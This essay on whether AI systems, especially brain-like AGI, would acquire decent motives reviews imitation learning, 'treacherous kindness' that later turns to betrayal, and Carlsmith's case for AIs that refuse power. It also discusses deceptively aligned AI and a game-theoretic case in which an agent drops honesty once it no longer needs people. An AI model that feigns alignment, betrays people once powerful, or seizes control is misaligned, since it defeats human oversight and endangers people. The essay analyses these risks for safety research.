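Language models are the best evidence that a machine can behave decently without a reward for sympathy. A model writes what it predicts a person would write, so it copies people's polite and helpful replies along with everything else they write.

Byrnes uses partly invented numbers for a difficult mathematical proof to illustrate how much a model gains from learning to predict text. The chance that the model writes a correct proof might be 10⁻⁵⁰ when its connections are random, 0.1% after it learns to predict text, 1% after training on ratings, and 30% after training on problems with checkable answers. Learning to predict text accounts for about 156 of the roughly 164 doublings in that chance.

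Byrnes thinks models get most of their character in the same way. In human writing, kindness usually doesn't turn into betrayal when circumstances change. Suppose that after learning to predict text, a model shows lasting kindness in 50% of cases, treacherous kindness that would end in betrayal in 1%, and rude or incoherent behavior in 49%. Training on ratings removes the rude and incoherent behavior, but raters can't tell the two kinds of kindness apart, so lasting kindness rises to 98% and treacherous kindness to 2%. Training on checkable tasks then rewards whatever succeeds, and he expects this to increase the treacherous share.

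Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction. Their view carries some weight because they also helped write the argument that reward-maximizing agents would seize control of their reward. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* is more doubtful. It accepts that developers can select a helpful character from the many that a language model has learned to imitate, but argues that this does not fully explain current AI and may not hold for future AI.

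A brain-like AGI wouldn't get this benefit automatically, because its predictions don't turn directly into actions. Byrnes thinks people imitate one another only when they want to, and that this wanting comes from reward. An AGI that learned from all the world's text the way a person does would know how kind people talk, and would talk that way when it was useful to the AGI.

Builders could combine the two methods. For example, a language model could propose actions a person might take, and a planner could carry out the one that V rates highest. Suppose 1 proposal in 1,000 would harm someone for a large profit, and V, trained on a task reward, always prefers it. A planner that considers 10 proposals before each decision will choose a harmful one about 1% of the time, and one that considers 10,000 will almost always do so. The hybrid would be about as decent as the people it imitates if it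 searched very little, but its builders would want it to search more to find better plans.

In the comments on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes argues more generally that hybrids would become ruthless. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for thousands of years and asks whether they would invent new sciences, as humanity has. They would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep, and he thinks the choice would have to depend on what achieves their goals. This selection would replace more and more of what the models had learned from human text.

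A reader pointed out that people in the box would also keep the ideas that worked, but their social drives would stop them from becoming ruthless. A good enough imitation of people might include those drives. This seems to be the best argument for a hybrid, because an agent that already cared about people would have a reason to protect that concern when it changed itself. But the same reader thought builders would probably make such a system ruthless by accident unless they were very skilled or extremely lucky.

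### Motives that are close enough

An AGI might not need human motives to be safe. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues this in a critique of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI trained by current methods will have alien drives that lead to catastrophe. Carlsmith agrees that the motives will probably be strange. But he thinks that aiming for an AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power leaves much more room for error than giving an AI goals it could safely pursue without limit.

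He compares the task to recognizing cats. A program can label cat photographs reliably even if it makes mistakes that no person would, because it only has to be right about the photographs it is given. If it had to create the most catlike image possible, small errors in its concept of a cat would matter more. Similarly, an AI might care about "schmonesty", which differs from honesty in some unusual cases. It would be as safe as an honest AI if those cases never came up.

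The refusal has to be about the AI's own actions. An agent that wanted as few lies as possible in the world might tell one today to prevent five tomorrow. Carlsmith wants an agent that would refuse to lie today, even if it knew that it would tell five lies later as a result.

Carlsmith sees several ways for this to fail. An AI taught not to lie might find a way to take over without lying. A weak aversion to seeking power might be outweighed by a large enough gain, and a very strong one might make the AI too cautious to be useful. He thinks relying on AIs much smarter than people to refuse power would be extremely dangerous. He is more hopeful about AIs of intermediate ability, especially while people can still limit what those AIs can do.

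Carlsmith's optimism applies less to a brain-like AGI. It rests partly on the good behavior of today's models, which learn human concepts from text before developers shape their motives. A brain-like AGI could also learn what honesty means, but its motives would come from its reward. Carlsmith also admits that his argument doesn't solve the problem of an AI that only pretends to be aligned, and Byrnes expects behaviorist rewards to produce such an AI. If Carlsmith is right, builders don't have to reproduce human guilt, but they still need a reward that teaches an agent to refuse bad actions even when nobody would find out.

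### Cooperation that pays

Selfish agents can also treat each other well when it benefits them. Suppose two agents trade repeatedly, and an agent that has been cheated cheats in every later round. In each round they earn 3 each if both are honest and 1 each if both cheat. If only one cheats, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. With a discount factor of γ per round, staying honest is worth 3/(1 − γ) and cheating is worth 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Honesty is better whenever γ is above 0.5, so a patient agent will be honest even if it doesn't care about its partner.

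Learning agents don't always discover this. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) trained pairs of agents on a repeated game of this kind. Agents that learned independently failed to cooperate. Agents that accounted for how their own actions would change what the other learned arrived at tit for tat, cooperating with a partner that cooperated last time and cheating one that cheated. The hunters in Leibo's Wolfpack game also cooperated because it earned them more reward.

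The agreement between the traders depends on the cheated partner's power to punish. Let p be what the cheat earns per round after its partner has turned against it. Honesty is better when

3 > 5(1 − γ) + γp.

With γ = 0.999, this holds for any p below about 2.998, so a patient agent will stay honest if it would be even slightly worse off without its partner. But suppose the agent has built robots that can do its partner's work, and would earn 4 alone. Then honesty is the worse choice for any γ below 1, so the agent has no reason to keep the agreement. Its earlier honesty gave its partner no warning of this.

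Byrnes thinks people often miss this point because their own social drives lead them to assume that an agent with selfish reasons to cooperate in 95% of situations will also cooperate in the other 5%. In the comments on *Against empathy-by-default*, a reader defended something like that assumption, arguing that being nice brings good results almost everywhere, so the habit lasts. Byrnes answered that driving a car was illegal, dangerous and taboo for him throughout his childhood, yet he started driving without hesitation when he was old enough.

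The reader's argument is reasonable for people, who rarely become powerful enough to stop needing others. But an AGI might, and its habit of honesty would then be as fragile as the trading agent's reluctance to cheat customers.

### People with weak or damaged social drives

Human psychology provides the only direct evidence on what intelligence is like when the social drives are unusual. Most of it concerns psychopathy, a set of traits, including callousness, manipulation and impulsiveness, that people have to different degrees.

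Studies find little connection between psychopathic traits and intelligence. *Psychopathy, intelligence and emotional responding in a non-forensic sample* found no significant link between intelligence and either of its two psychopathy factors. *Psychopathy and Decision-Making* found correlations of 0.12, 0.13 and 0.19 between scores on a reasoning test and three psychopathy factors in about 60 offenders, none of them statistically significant. With so few people, a correlation would have to reach about 0.25 to be significant, so the study could have missed a small effect. *Facets of Psychopathy, Intelligence, and Aggressive Antisocial Behaviors in Young Violent Offenders* found one weak link, in which offenders with more of the emotional traits, such as lack of empathy, scored slightly lower on intelligence.

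The evidence on moral knowledge in psychopathy is mixed. According to *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies*, one influential study found that psychiatric patients legally classified as having psychopathic disorder had trouble distinguishing moral wrongs from breaches of convention. Many later studies found normal moral reasoning in psychopathic people. Cardinale and Marsh (2015) offer a partial explanation in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*. In three studies, people with more psychopathic traits judged physical harm much as others did, but their judgments about frightening people were impaired.

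People can also know what is right without choosing it, as Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013) reported in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*. Byrnes expects roughly this of an AGI that learned about morality from books. However, the research reviewed in *Beyond Trolleyology* found that people with more psychopathic traits were less sensitive to moral norms in both their judgments and their decisions.

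Psychopathic traits predict bad conduct only loosely. *Associations Between Conduct Disorder, Neurodevelopmental Problems and Psychopathic Personality Traits*, a Swedish study of 8,759 young twins, found a correlation of 0.28 between these traits and symptoms of conduct disorder (persistent aggression and serious rule-breaking), so one accounts for about 8% of the variation in the other. The traits correlated more strongly with symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, at 0.47.

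Callousness may matter less for crime than impulsiveness does. Among the young violent offenders, aggression was most strongly linked to an impulsive lifestyle and a history of antisocial behavior, though the second link exists partly because both measures count past misconduct. Aggression had no significant link to charm and manipulation. *Dangerously Intelligent* (Silverio, Lyons and Burton, 2023) summarizes earlier research linking callous, unemotional psychopathy to success in education and careers, and impulsive psychopathy to crime. This suggests that some callous people get what they want without breaking the law.

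*Impairment of Social and Moral Behavior Related to Early Damage in Human Prefrontal Cortex* (Anderson, Bechara and colleagues, 1999) describes two adults whose prefrontal cortex was damaged before they were 16 months old. Both had normal basic cognitive abilities but behaved very badly toward other people, and punishment had little effect on them. Their moral reasoning was also poor, whereas people who suffer such damage as adults usually still know moral rules. So these two patients apparently needed that part of the cortex to learn morality from the people who raised them.

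Damage to the amygdala can have nearly the opposite effect. In *The Human Amygdala in Social Judgment*, Adolphs, Tranel and Damasio (1998) found that three people who had lost the amygdala on both sides judged strangers more trustworthy and approachable than other people did. They had lost some of their caution about others, which is different from losing concern for them.

In Byrnes's account, the prefrontal cortex and the amygdala both belong to the learning subsystem. These patients presumably still had the innate circuits that produce social rewards but had lost part of the system that learns to use them. Their cases show that someone with normal cognitive abilities can fail to behave decently, but they don't show what a person without any social drives would be like.

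Millidge points out that people with psychopathy often learn poorly from punishment and take reckless risks, so they differ from others in more than their sympathy. They also keep some social drives, such as an interest in manipulating people, which may have helped them learn language and social skills as children. Studies of psychopathy support Byrnes's claim that a person can have normal intelligence with much less sympathy and guilt than usual, but they don't test whether a machine with no social drives could become generally intelligent.

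Many people with psychopathic traits never become violent, which suggests that a callous agent need not do harm. But these people live among others about as strong as they are, who can fire, sue or imprison them. An AGI in the same position might behave as well as they do, for the same reasons.
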